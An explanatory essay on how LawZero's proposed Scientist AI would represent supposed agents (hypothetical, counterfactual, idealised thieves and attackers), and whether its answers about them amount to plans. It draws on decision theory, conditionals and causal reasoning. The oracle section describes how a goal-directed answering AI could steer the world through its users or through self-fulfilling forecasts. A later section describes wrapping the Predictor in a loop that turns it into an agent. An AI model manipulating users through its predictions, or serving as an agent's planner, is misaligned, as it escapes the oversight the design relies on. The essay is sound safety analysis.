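# Supposed Agents in Text: How a World Model Represents Them and Whether Answers About Them Are Plans

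## Imagined agents in ordinary writing, and an AI meant to explain that writing

A supposed agent is an agent that a writer reasons about without claiming that it exists. Writers of security manuals reason about attackers, economists about buyers who know every price, and lawyers about what a reasonable person would have noticed. An AI system that learns about the world from text has to represent many such agents. How it does so matters especially for one family of proposals in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm), in which a system would explain and predict the world but never act in it. Anyone could ask such a system how a thief would proceed, even though it would plan no thefts of its own.

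A museum's files might contain these three passages:

> A rational thief would not bother with the café. The till is empty by six, and the door has an alarm.

> The paintings in the east wing are worth three times as much as those in the west. Each night the guard can watch one wing and the thief can enter one. If the guard watches the east wing on three nights in four, the thief does equally well in either wing.

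> Before you lock up, walk the building as a thief would. Try every handle. Write down what opens.

The café passage is an argument about where locks are worth the money. The passage about the two wings is a strategic analysis of a game between a guard and a thief. The thief can take three units of value from the east wing, which is unguarded one night in four, or one unit from the west wing, which is unguarded three nights in four. Either way the thief can expect three quarters of a unit a night, and any other guard schedule would make one wing the better target. The last passage is an instruction to a staff member. All three could be good advice even if no thief has ever entered the museum.

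The thief whom the member of staff imitates is a *hypothetical agent*, one that may or may not exist. So is the thief in "a thief who knew the timetable would come at two, when the shifts change". A *counterfactual agent* is contrary to known fact. Suppose a burglar came at eleven and ran into a guard, and someone later writes, "had the thief known the timetable, he would have come at two." The thief in that sentence is counterfactual because the actual burglar did not know the timetable. The rational thief of the café argument and the thief in the game are *idealised agents*, with properties that no real agent has, such as never panicking or miscounting the nights. The labels can overlap, since a perfectly rational thief who might turn up next week is both hypothetical and idealised.

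These agents are neither real people nor characters in a story. The burglar who came at eleven left fingerprints, so a detective can find out what he did. A novelist can decide what her thief does, but whoever wrote the café argument can't, because what that thief would do depends on facts about the café. If the till turns out to hold a week's takings, the argument is much weaker, even if no thief ever comes.

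Some agents are partly real and partly imagined. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, gives the example of a user who asks how an expert chemist such as Albert Hofmann would synthesise LSD in the user's position. Hofmann was real but was never in that position, so the question is about a counterfactual agent with his name and skills.

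### The oracle and the Scientist AI

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Such a system seems easier to keep safe than one that sends emails and moves money. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work on the idea, including a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and share its main worry. People act on answers, so an oracle affects the world through its users, and if it had goals it could pursue them that way. Even the goal of long-run accuracy would be bad, since an oracle could become more accurate by making the world more predictable. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as when a predicted election result shifts votes. If several forecasts would each come true once published, an oracle could in effect choose among them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested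 AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that older oracle research tried to contain a superintelligence that was already complete. They plan instead to train the system while it is contained, in a way that probably prevents it from ever forming preferences.

That system is the Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the work, launched LawZero in June 2025 to build it. The February 2025 version has two components. The first is a world model, a representation of how the world works from which a system can derive predictions. It generates causal theories that would explain the data and weights them by their posterior probability, which is the prior probability updated on the data. The second is an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. The system is trained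 to explain human writing rather than continue it in the same vein. This requires training data that marks what somebody said as a statement rather than a fact, which LawZero calls contextualization.

The 2026 version divides the work a little differently and has new names for the parts. The *Predictor* is a function. It takes a query, made up of a statement y and a context x, and returns a number between 0 and 1, written Q(y | x). The number should approximate the posterior

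P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n the training data, a fixed set of n records. The Predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next.

The *Explainer* proposes latent variables, which are statements that would help to explain the matter at hand and whose truth nobody has observed directly. Suppose the query is whether someone will try the museum's loading bay this year. The Explainer might propose the statement "the code to the loading bay has leaked", but only the Predictor assesses whether it is true. The Predictor might assign a probability of 0.1 to a leak, 0.3 to an attempt if the code has leaked, and 0.02 to an attempt if it has not. The probability of an attempt is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048. A well-trained Predictor should arrive at the same figure when it answers the query directly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) identifies this agreement with the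 law of total probability, and a system that violates the law gives answers that depend on how the question was broken up. Bengio and his co-authors expect the quick, direct answers to be less coherent, which is part of the reason for having an Explainer.

This arrangement allows the Explainer to be less trustworthy than the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two parts "generator" and "estimator", say it does not matter if the generator sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as something neutral evaluates them. The arrangement therefore requires the Predictor to be neutral.

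The *scaffold* is ordinary program code around the Predictor that calls it, and other tools if needed, and determines what to release. Any selection it makes must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. The scaffold can also be the part that acts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic scaffold proposes to deploy a software patch, while the Predictor supervises and forecasts the consequences of possible actions.

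The *guardrail* is the same Predictor used in a second role. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability that the harm occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't) by a set threshold or more, the system returns no prediction. Suppose a user asks which museum door fails to latch, and the specified harm is a theft. If the risk of theft is 1 in 1,000 with the answer withheld and 1 in 100 with it released, the odds rise about tenfold and the natural log-odds rise by about 2.3, so the system would withhold the answer at a threshold of 2 but release it at a threshold of 3. The designers have to choose the threshold and define harm. Because the same Predictor makes the estimates, the check can be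 no better than its forecasts of harm, which is why the 2026 paper focuses mainly on a theorem about how rarely training would produce a Predictor that is dangerous even with its guardrail.

All of this describes a design. When LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA in July, it had yet to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September the Canadian and German governments backed the next phase with 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Nobody can yet ask a full-scale Scientist AI about thieves, so the evidence for now consists of the specification, the arguments about it, and experiments on other kinds of model.

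### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and his co-authors call the Predictor non-agentic, and the meaning of that claim depends on what an agent is. In their 2025 paper, they start from decision theory, in which a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and takes the action with the highest expected utility (the average value to the agent of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). They point out that real actors only approximate this ideal, and we still want to count those actors as agents. So they describe agency by three properties, which they call pillars, each of which comes in degrees.

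*Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

A system is *goal-directed* if it prefers some outcomes in the world to others, all else being equal, and favours behaviour that serves those preferences. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts things into classes, has no such preference if its training simply fits its probabilities to the observations. But if the designer counts one class twice as heavily as the other, the classifier has a preference by this definition. So a routine choice about training can make a system goal-directed, even if the system has nothing like a desire.

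*Intelligence* covers knowledge and the ability to learn, remember and reason.

The Scientist AI restricts affordances and goal-directedness but lets intelligence grow as far as it can. Its affordances are restricted because the Predictor can only return probabilities, and each consistent query has just one correct probability, so a perfectly trained Predictor would have nothing to choose. A real one will only come close, and Bengio and colleagues treat the remaining error as a problem to manage. To limit goal-directedness, the training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. Bengio and colleagues think a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one of the three would deal with most of the ways people might lose control of an AI. They restrict two for redundancy.

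The comparison also shows a risk, because other people may want the paintings, and they can ask him. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user builds a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers and feeds the resulting observations into the next question. The missing pillars then come from outside the Predictor. The program supplies the affordances, and the wording of the question supplies the goal as a property of a supposed agent, such as "a thief who wanted the coin collection". The Predictor contributes only the intelligence, and its training is unchanged. The 2026 paper accepts this as a matter of definition, noting that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. Its safety argument covers goals that arise inside the Predictor,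 but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agentic scaffolds. This gap is relevant to current work, since LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) names agentic extensions as one of the group's research directions.

### Two questions and three views

One question is how a system that learns by explaining text would represent a merely supposed agent. The burglar who came at eleven can help explain a police report. It is much less clear what the rational thief explains, since he did not cause the café argument and the argument is no evidence that he exists.

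The other question is whether the system's answers about such an agent are agentic plans. An *agent query* is a question about what some agent, real or supposed, would do. A Predictor returns only a number, but a scaffold can still build a plan from its answers by submitting many statements in turn. If "a thief who wanted the coins would come in by the loading bay" gets 0.6 and the same statement about the skylight gets 0.1, sorting the statements by number gives the first step of a burglary, and the scaffold can find the second step in the same way.

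People disagree about whether it is risky for an AI to predict what an agent would do, and they hold three main views. The first is that predicting an agent is different from being one. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* gives the example of a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The second is that a good answer is already a plan, because anyone who follows an accurate account of what a competent thief would do commits a competent theft, regardless of what the system that gave the account wanted, if anything. The third is that the risk depends on which agent the question calls up. Asking about an ordinary burglar could be fairly harmless, while asking about a flawless strategist with its own aims could bring those aims into the answer.

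## What a sentence such as "a rational attacker would" claims

Whether an answer about a thief is a plan depends partly on what the answer claims. The sentence "a rational thief would go to gallery A" could mean five different things, and the wording rarely shows which one the writer means. A mathematician could mean it as a theorem about a game. A cryptographer who writes about attackers is usually making a claim about every move an attacker could make. A police analyst might be predicting what real thieves do, and a consultant might be advising the museum to move a guard. A philosopher could write a very similar sentence to ask readers what they think it is rational to do.

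### The same game as a theorem and as a forecast

Suppose the guard and the thief play the same kind of game as in the two wings, but over two galleries. Gallery A is worth 4 to the thief and gallery B is worth 1, and he gets nothing if the guard is in the gallery he enters. He knows how often the guard watches each gallery, but not where the guard is tonight.

If the guard watches A on 70% of nights and B on 30%, the thief can expect an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from gallery A and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from gallery B. A thief who maximises his expected takings therefore always goes to A. This is a theorem, since it follows from the numbers and the definition of a maximiser. If thieves at this museum turned out to prefer B, that would show that they weren't maximising or that they valued the paintings differently, but the theorem would still be true.

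If the guard watches A on 80% of nights, both galleries give the thief 0.8, so he is indifferent and neither choice is a theorem. He would certainly choose A at 79% and B at 81%. Nobody expects real people to switch so abruptly, which is one reason to want a separate theory for forecasts.

The economists McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed one in which people choose better options more often, but not always. In its most common form, the probability that the thief goes to A is

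P(A) = e^(λU_A) / (e^(λU_A) + e^(λU_B)),

where U_A and U_B are his expected takings from the two galleries and λ is his sensitivity to the difference. At λ = 0 he might as well toss a coin, and as λ grows he comes closer and closer to the perfect maximiser. With λ = 1 and the guard in A on 70% of nights, P(A) is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.7), or about 62%. At 80% it is exactly one half, and between 79% and 81% it falls only from about 51% to 49%. In McKelvey and Palfrey's full theory every player errs in this way and expects the others to do so too. Here the guard's schedule is given in advance, so the thief's half of the theory is enough.

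The value of λ has to come from observation, and it depends on the units. If someone valued the same galleries at 40 and 10 and kept λ at 1, the forecast for A would rise from 62% to over 99%, although the theorem would be unchanged.

### Thieves who act as if they were rational

Many economists would use the theorem itself as the forecast. In the best-known defence of this practice, Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations before each shot, but we can predict his shots well by supposing that he plays as if he did, because he would hardly be an expert otherwise. Friedman thought that businesses similarly behave as if they maximised their returns, partly because those that fall far short tend to run out of money. On this view, the rational thief can be a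 good basis for a forecast even if actual thieves have never heard of expected value.

The theory can fail Friedman's own test. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, paid people recruited online to play the attacker. Each player saw eight gates, three of which had guards behind them, and chose one to open. The screen showed the chance that each gate had a guard, the reward for an unguarded gate and the penalty for a guarded one. A rational player would always have picked the gate with the highest expected score. In choices that weren't used to fit the study's models, 67% of players picked a different gate.

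Quantal response, with λ set to 0.55 from an earlier round of play, was no better than perfect rationality at predicting the single most popular gate, because the likeliest choice in that model is also the best one. But it was much better at predicting how the choices were spread over the eight gates. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, its distance from the actual shares was 0.22, against 0.76 for perfect rationality. Guard schedules computed for quantal attackers also beat those computed for perfect ones by a statistically significant margin in six of the seven sets of payoffs. In one game, about a tenth of the players chose a gate with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. Two of the defence methods had left it almost unguarded because they assumed that attackers would choose something close to the best option.

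Friedman could reply that every theory has a range in which it works. The simple law of falling bodies is accurate for a ball dropped from a roof and useless for a feather. That seems right, but then somebody has to find out which thieves the theory predicts accurately. Friedman's argument from survival is also weaker for thieves than for businesses, because an amateur may try to rob only one museum in his life.

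Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response can fit any behaviour in any game of the standard kind unless further assumptions are made about people's errors. Without such assumptions, it therefore predicts nothing. The formula with a single λ avoids this problem because it always gives the better of two galleries at least half of the visits. It would be wrong if most thieves went to B when A was the better choice.

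### A saboteur who can try everything

Cryptographers often write about an attacker without forecasting anything. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983), which shaped how the field reasons about attackers, studies the rules by which two people exchange secret messages. It assumes that anyone can encrypt a message for a given person, but only that person can decrypt it. It also assumes a saboteur who "tries everything he can". He can intercept any message, replace it with another and start conversations as a legitimate user of the network.

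In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, recast here with museum staff, the curator encrypts the vault code so that only the guard can read it, and sends it with her name on the outside. The guard confirms receipt by encrypting the code for whoever is named on the message and sending it back. The saboteur intercepts the curator's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it, so the guard returns the code in a form the saboteur can read. This attack fails if the curator encrypts her name together with the code, and Dolev and Yao proved that version secure. They also found that adding another layer of encryption to the secure version makes it breakable again.

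Dolev and Yao define a protocol as insecure if some sequence of permitted moves reveals the message, and secure otherwise. So "an attacker would learn the code" means that at least one such sequence exists, even if no person would ever think of it. They call their definition conservative because some of the saboteur's moves depend on another user starting a conversation, which may never happen.

The two-gallery game also supports a claim about every strategy. If the guard watches A on 80% of nights, no thief can expect more than 0.8 a night, whether he calculates or tosses a coin. But "a thief would go to gallery A" is false as a claim about every strategy, because a thief can always go to B.

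"Every strategy" here means every strategy in the model. Dolev and Yao assumed that the encryption was unbreakable. Cryptographers later broke a protocol that others had proved secure in a model of this type, using a kind of attack the model left out. The proof was still correct about the saboteur in the model, but real attackers had more options than he did.

### What "suppose" and "would" do

The sentence about the rational thief contains no "if", but it works like a conditional. It describes what such a thief does, on the supposition that there is one.

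The philosopher Frank Ramsey described how people handle such sentences in a passage published in 1931, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* reproduces. He wrote that when two people argue about "if p, then q" and neither is sure about p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then arguing about q. This is now called the Ramsey test. Suppose the museum's head of security thinks the probability that a thief comes this year is 0.1, and the probability that one comes and goes to gallery A is 0.06. Supposing that a thief comes means setting aside the possibility that no thief comes, so the probability that he goes to A is 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6.

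Logic textbooks offer a simpler reading, on which "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false or q is true, but this makes the sentence probable whenever p is improbable. "If a thief comes, he will go to gallery A" would get a probability of 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96, but even "if a thief comes, he will steal the café's teaspoons" would get at least 0.9, because a thief probably won't come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) raises this objection with the case of someone who expects a party to lose an election and doubts that it would double income tax if it won. On the textbook reading, her opinions are inconsistent. The problem is especially bad for supposed agents because most of them are unlikely to exist, so nearly everything written about them would probably be true.

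A conditional probability such as the 0.6 can't in general be treated as the probability that the whole conditional is true. The philosopher David Lewis proved this in 1976, and the wiki article *Ramsey test* summarises the result. Suppose the probability of "if a thief comes, a painting will disappear" always equals the probability of a disappearance given a thief, however much one learns. Someone who learns that a painting has disappeared must then give the conditional a probability of 1, and someone who learns that none has disappeared must give it 0. By the law of total probability, its probability beforehand is therefore 1 × P(disappearance) + 0 × P(no disappearance), which equals P(disappearance). A painting would then be no more likely to disappear if a thief comes than if none does, which is absurd.

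This suggests querying the Scientist AI's Predictor with "a thief comes" in the context and "he goes to gallery A" in the statement, instead of asking for the probability of the whole conditional.

The Ramsey test is hard to apply when everyone knows that the supposition is false. The burglar who came at eleven did not know the timetable, so nobody who knows this can add "he knew the timetable" to their beliefs without contradiction. Ramsey thought that the question then had meaning only as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. The two kinds of conditional can also warrant different levels of confidence. Suppose a painting is missing and the police suspect the porter. "If the porter didn't take it, someone else did" is almost certain, but "If the porter hadn't taken it, someone else would have" is much more doubtful, because it requires a second thief who was ready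 to take the painting.

Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that we imagine a situation where the supposition is true and as little else as possible differs from the actual one. The conditional is true if its second half is true in that situation. In the burglar's case, the guards still change shifts at two and he still wants the coins, but now he knows the timetable. Lewis gave a similar account in 1973, but he allowed several situations to be equally close to the actual one and required the second half to be true in all of them. Some philosophers prefer accounts without truth conditions of this sort. *Counterfactuals* (Edgington 2008) argues that Ramsey's approach, on which a conditional expresses a belief held under a supposition, also works for counterfactuals.

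Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts can require different probabilities for the same sentence. When the guard watches A on 80% of nights, the rational thief is indifferent between A and B, and nothing makes a situation in which he goes to A closer than one in which he goes to B. On Lewis's account, "he would go to A" and "he would go to B" are both false, so each should get a probability of 0. On Stalnaker's account, one of them is true, even if nothing determines which, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

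Both accounts also require a decision about what to keep the same. That decision is hard when the agent is idealised, because making a clumsy burglar perfectly rational changes a lot about him. He might learn the guard's schedule, or he might decide that burglary isn't worth the risk. The two-gallery game avoids the second possibility by setting no penalty for getting caught. If the thief lost 3 whenever he met the guard, and the guard was in A on 70% of nights, the thief could expect −0.9 from gallery A and −0.2 from gallery B, so a rational thief would stay at home.

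Suppositions also tend to last longer than one sentence. The linguist Craige Roberts described this in the late 1980s and named it modal subordination ("modal" words, such as "might" and "would", concern possibilities). Van Rooij's *A Modal Analysis of Presupposition and Modal Subordination* discusses one of Roberts's examples: "A thief might break into the house. He might take the silver." Here "he" need not refer to an actual thief. If the second sentence were "He is hiding behind the hedge", the speaker would have to mean a particular person.

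*Modal Subordination* (Roberts, 2015), a later survey, explains the difference by the word "would" or "might" in the second sentence. Such a word always concerns a range of possibilities, which the reader takes from the sentence before. If the text continues "he would take the silver", the reader considers only the possibilities in which a thief breaks in. Each of these contains a thief, so "he" has someone to refer to. "Is" has no such range, so the reader looks for a thief in the actual world and finds none.

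This also explains why the second sentence can be a strong claim even when the first is a weak one. Someone who writes "A thief might come in. He would go for the coins" is committed to the coins being the thief's target if he comes at all, not merely to the possibility that a thief comes in and goes for them. If there is a 0.1 chance that a thief comes this year, and he would certainly take the coins, the second sentence has a probability of 1, while the probability of losing the coins to a thief this year is only 0.1.

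Several of Roberts's examples would be easy for a machine to misread. The supposition can come from a question, as in "What if a thief gets into the east wing?" "Then we're ruined." The answer is in the plain present tense, but nobody is ruined yet. The supposition can also come from a denial, as in "No thief got in last night. He would have set off the alarm." Here "he" refers to a thief the writer has just said did not exist. Roberts also shows that a supposition can build up over several sentences. In a threat analysis, the writer might first suppose a thief with a copied key, then give him an accomplice among the guards, and a page later write that "the camera would be off". A system that read only this last sentence could not tell which suppositions it depended on.

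### Advice and appeals to judgement

A consultant who writes "A rational thief would try the loading bay first" may be telling the museum to secure the loading bay. A thief could read the same sentence as advice to try breaking in there first.

Good advice for the museum depends on which of the other claims it can rely on. Suppose the museum loses whatever the thief gains. If the guard watches A on 80% of nights, the average loss is 0.8 a night whatever the thief does. If thieves follow the quantal forecast with λ = 1, the museum can lower its average loss to about 0.71 by watching A on about 93% of nights. But a thief who studied that schedule would always go to B, and the museum would lose an average of 0.93 a night. Whether to take that risk depends on how much the museum trusts the forecast.

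Thought experiments in philosophy use the same form of words for another purpose. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. Nozick (1969) introduced it in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* by asking the reader to imagine a being that predicts people's choices very reliably. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) describe the setup in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The being put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

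Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time. People who take only the opaque box then get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. This seems to be a decisive argument for taking one box. The argument for taking both is that the being has already made its prediction, so you get $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

The two arguments correspond to two ways of supposing. In the Ramsey test, you add "I take one box" to what you already know, and you should conclude that the million is almost certainly there. On Stalnaker's account, you change only your choice, so the contents of the box stay the same and taking one box always gets you less. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues against the second way of reasoning. It claims that someone who expects to take both boxes could justify doing so only by the aim of getting more than they would if they took one, and that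 this aim is not intelligible.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. The wiki article *Newcomb's problem* reports that they were still divided in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, where 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. A philosopher who writes "a rational agent would take both boxes" is asking readers to consider the case and see whether they agree. The sentence isn't a theorem that everyone accepts, because the dispute is about what rationality requires, and it would also be a poor forecast.

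### Settling the claim before giving a probability

Suppose someone asks the Predictor how probable it is that a rational thief would go to gallery A when the guard is there on 70% of nights. The answer should be 1 if the statement is a theorem about a maximiser, about 0.62 if it is a forecast about thieves with a sensitivity of 1, and 0 if it is a claim about every possible strategy. If the statement is advice, it has no probability until someone restates it, perhaps as "the museum will lose less if the guard spends more nights in gallery A". If it is an appeal to the reader's judgement, the Predictor could estimate how many readers would agree, but that forecast wouldn't settle what is rational.

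A system unsure whether the sentence meant the theorem or the forecast might give each a weight of one half and return 0.81. That could be a fair estimate of the chance that the writer's claim was true, whichever claim it was, but it would not help anyone decide where to post a guard. Marking the sentence as something a named source said, as LawZero intends to do with its training data, doesn't remove the ambiguity. The query has to state the claim in full, for example "gallery A gives the higher expected takings" or "the next thief will go to gallery A".

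The choice also affects how useful an answer is to a burglar. Someone who acted on the theorem would take 1.2 a night on average. Someone who imitated the forecast thief, mistakes included, would go to B more than a third of the time and take about 1.0. But a program that used the forecast to pick the most likely option every time would go to A every night and take 1.2. So even an honest forecast about careless thieves can reveal the best move, provided their mistakes are scattered and the best move is still the most common.

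## How a world model that explains text would record a supposed agent

The museum's head of security sends her staff a memo:

> Suppose a thief knows the guards' timetable. A rational thief would enter at the shift change. So lock the side door then. Three museums were robbed at shift changes.

Her staff can tell that she has no particular thief in mind and that she thinks the three robberies really happened. An AI system that learns from the memo needs some way to distinguish the supposed thief from the robberies she believes happened. LawZero's design does this through contextualization, which marks each statement as something a person said.

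### Two kinds of record

The Scientist AI's Predictor works only with statements that are true or false, and much of what people write is neither. "Hello!" is one example, and Bengio and colleagues count "Red is the best color" as another because it expresses a preference. Adding context solves the problem, since "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is either true or false.

A contextualized dataset has two kinds of records. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named agent uttered something, with the source, venue and time, and it may mark the utterance as a claim about the world. The record is true as long as the utterance took place. Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, it is true that he wrote it. Most text becomes a communication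 act by default. Bengio (2025) says in a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that even the claims in scientific papers do.

This should make the model less swayed by repetition. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat it, while a model trained on contextualized text would learn more about the people who write it. Similarly, if a thousand security blogs copied the memo's line about shift changes, the copies would be good evidence about security blogs but would add almost no evidence about thieves.

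A Predictor trained mostly on communication acts might learn what people say without ever learning to judge whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a query involves a communication act that asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent variables. To explain why the head of security wrote that three museums were robbed at shift changes, the Explainer has to propose "three museums were robbed at shift changes", and the Predictor has to give that statement a probability. The Explainer can also propose other explanations, such as "she wants a bigger budget". The Predictor's probabilities for all of these affect how well it explains the record, so it gets some training on truth even where nobody has verified anything.

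### The memo, sentence by sentence

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no algorithm. The description below applies their requirements to the memo, and a working system might handle some details differently.

The world model records each of the four sentences as a communication act, in the form "The head of security wrote in a memo to staff on 3 March: ...". If the memo is genuine, all four records are true, even though the sentences they quote are very different.

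| Sentence | What she did | Latent variables | Is the sentence true or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose a thief knows the guards' timetable | Made a supposition | None required, but a real leak could be why she wrote it | Neither |
| A rational thief would enter at the shift change | Made a claim under that supposition | Whether the claim is true | Depends on what she meant |
| So lock the side door then | Gave an instruction | None required, but her wishes and beliefs would help to explain it | Neither |
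| Three museums were robbed at shift changes | Made a claim about the past | Whether the claim is true | One or the other |

The supposition contains the statement "a thief knows the guards' timetable", but she didn't assert it, so the rule about asserted claims doesn't apply. The memo could still be weak evidence for it. Suppose the chance of a leak this year is 1 in 100, and that she would write a memo like this with probability 0.3 if there were a leak and 0.1 if there weren't. Given the memo, the chance of a leak is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.099), or about 3%. Now suppose she had instead written "A thief knows the guards' timetable", and that she would do this with probability 0.3 if there were a leak but only 0.001 if there weren't. The chance of a leak would then be about 75%. So a system that lost the word "suppose" would treat a routine exercise as strong evidence of a leak.

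The sentence about the rational thief is a claim, so the Explainer must include its truth as a latent variable. But the sentence could be read as a theorem, a forecast or in one of the other ways described in the last section. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to remain uncertain between these readings unless the data rule some out.

The claim also depends on the supposition in the sentence before it. The definition of a communication act does not mention suppositions, so a system that split the memo into four separate records would lose the condition. The system could instead keep the memo whole, or rewrite the claim as "if a thief knows the timetable and picks the option with the highest expected takings, he will enter at the shift change". But rewriting requires interpretation, and a wrong interpretation would be recorded as something the head of security had said. Bengio and colleagues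 expect such errors to be rare, and propose quality checks and more frequent abstention where safety is at stake.

The model would record an instruction much as it records "Hello!". Bengio says that if a web page contains an instruction, the system should learn only that somebody wrote it, possibly for a reason. If a head of security writes that the side door should be locked at shift changes, the record of this is not an instruction to the Predictor to lock it. The Explainer might propose that she wants the door locked and believes this would keep thieves out. It might also propose "locking the side door at shift changes would reduce thefts", which is true or false even though she never said exactly that.

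The claim about the three museums is the easiest of the four for this design. If the robberies happened, they could explain the memo, several police reports and a letter from an insurer. An alarm log from one of the museums would count as a direct measurement and so as a factual observation. The robberies are also evidence for the claim about the rational thief if that claim is a forecast, but not if it is a theorem.

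### A thief inside someone else's reasoning

To explain the memo properly, a world model needs several layers:

- An author, the head of security, wrote the memo.
- She had a purpose, which was to get the side door locked.
- To serve that purpose, she made a supposition.
- The supposition contains a thief.
- The thief has beliefs, such as that nobody watches the side door at the shift change, and goals, such as getting the coins.

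The author's purpose is a fact about a real person, although nobody can observe it. Bengio and colleagues class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer their probability. But no further evidence could uncover the supposed thief's beliefs, because there is no thief to have them. They are whatever follows from the supposition and what is generally true of thieves and museums.

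However, the head of security's beliefs about such a thief are part of the real world, and they helped cause the memo. So a supposed agent can help explain a text even though he never existed, because the author's idea of him influenced what she wrote.

Mistakes about the layers can lead to wrong answers. Suppose the guards changed shifts at two last year and now change at three, and the head of security asks her staff to imagine a thief with last year's timetable. He would come at two and run into a guard. To predict this, a system has to put the shift change at three in the imagined museum and at two in the imagined thief's beliefs. If it used the real time for both, it would predict a successful burglary at three.

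A system could also confuse the thief's goals with the author's and conclude that the head of security wants to get in by the side door. Occasionally that would be correct, since a head of security planning a theft might well write about the best time to enter. But he would be unlikely to add that someone should lock the door, so that instruction is strong evidence that the author wants to keep thieves out.

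### Asking about agents who cannot exist

The probability of y given x is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of x. If x has probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Bengio and colleagues therefore guarantee a unique answer only when the condition and the training data have a joint prior probability above zero. The Predictor would still return a number for an impossible condition, but there would be no correct number to train it toward, so the part of the safety argument that relies on a single correct answer doesn't cover such questions.

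Few supposed agents are impossible in this strict sense. A thief who comes next year is possible, and even one who walks through walls probably has a tiny nonzero probability, because the prior gives some weight to every causal model, including those with strange physics. Impossibility usually comes from contradictions. Suppose a thief always knows which wing the guard will watch and enters the other one, while the guard always knows which wing the thief will enter and watches that one. They can't both succeed on the same night, so the pair has probability zero, although either could exist alone.

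Very improbable agents cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a condition has a probability of one in a billion, and the condition and the answer together have a probability of 0.6 in a billion. The probability of the answer given the condition should then be 0.6, but an error of half a billionth in the joint probability would change it to 0.1 or to an impossible 1.1.

One remedy is to intervene instead of conditioning. *Conditioning* on x means learning that x is true, and *intervening* means setting x to be true from outside while leaving its causes alone. The results can be very different even for ordinary thieves. Suppose 1% of would-be thieves work at the museum. All of them know the timetable, and so do 1% of the outsiders. Thieves on the staff have keys, so they use the side door only 10% of the time, while outsiders who know the timetable use it 80% of the time. If we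 learn that a thief knows the timetable, there is about a 50% chance that he works at the museum, so the probability that he uses the side door is about 0.45. If somebody gives the timetable to a randomly chosen would-be thief, that thief is still almost certainly an outsider, so the probability that he uses the side door is about 0.79.

"Suppose a thief knows the guards' timetable" could mean either. If the museum wants to prepare for the thieves who actually know the timetable, it should use 0.45 and perhaps consider whether its staff are a risk. If a guard has just left a copy on a bus, 0.79 is closer to the right figure.

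Conditioning does even worse with counterfactuals. Suppose an alarm log recorded that the burglar in the earlier example came at eleven, and the question is when he would have come if he had known the timetable. Adding "he knew the timetable" to the records doesn't change the fact that he came at eleven, so conditioning gives a probability of zero that he came at two. The usual method, which comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses the evidence to work out what the burglar was like, changes only what he knew, and recalculates when he would have arrived. It never divides by the probability that he knew the timetable, so it can work however improbable that was.

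Bengio and colleagues build on Pearl's causal models, in which an equation gives each variable's value from its direct causes and some random noise. However, they require the Predictor to handle only interventions on its own published predictions, and these interventions may change only its beliefs about the future. They also note that their formal language does not yet include expressions for interventions. Changing what a burglar knew last year would require extending the theory. No intervention can help with the guard and thief who always anticipate each other, because their two equations have no solution.

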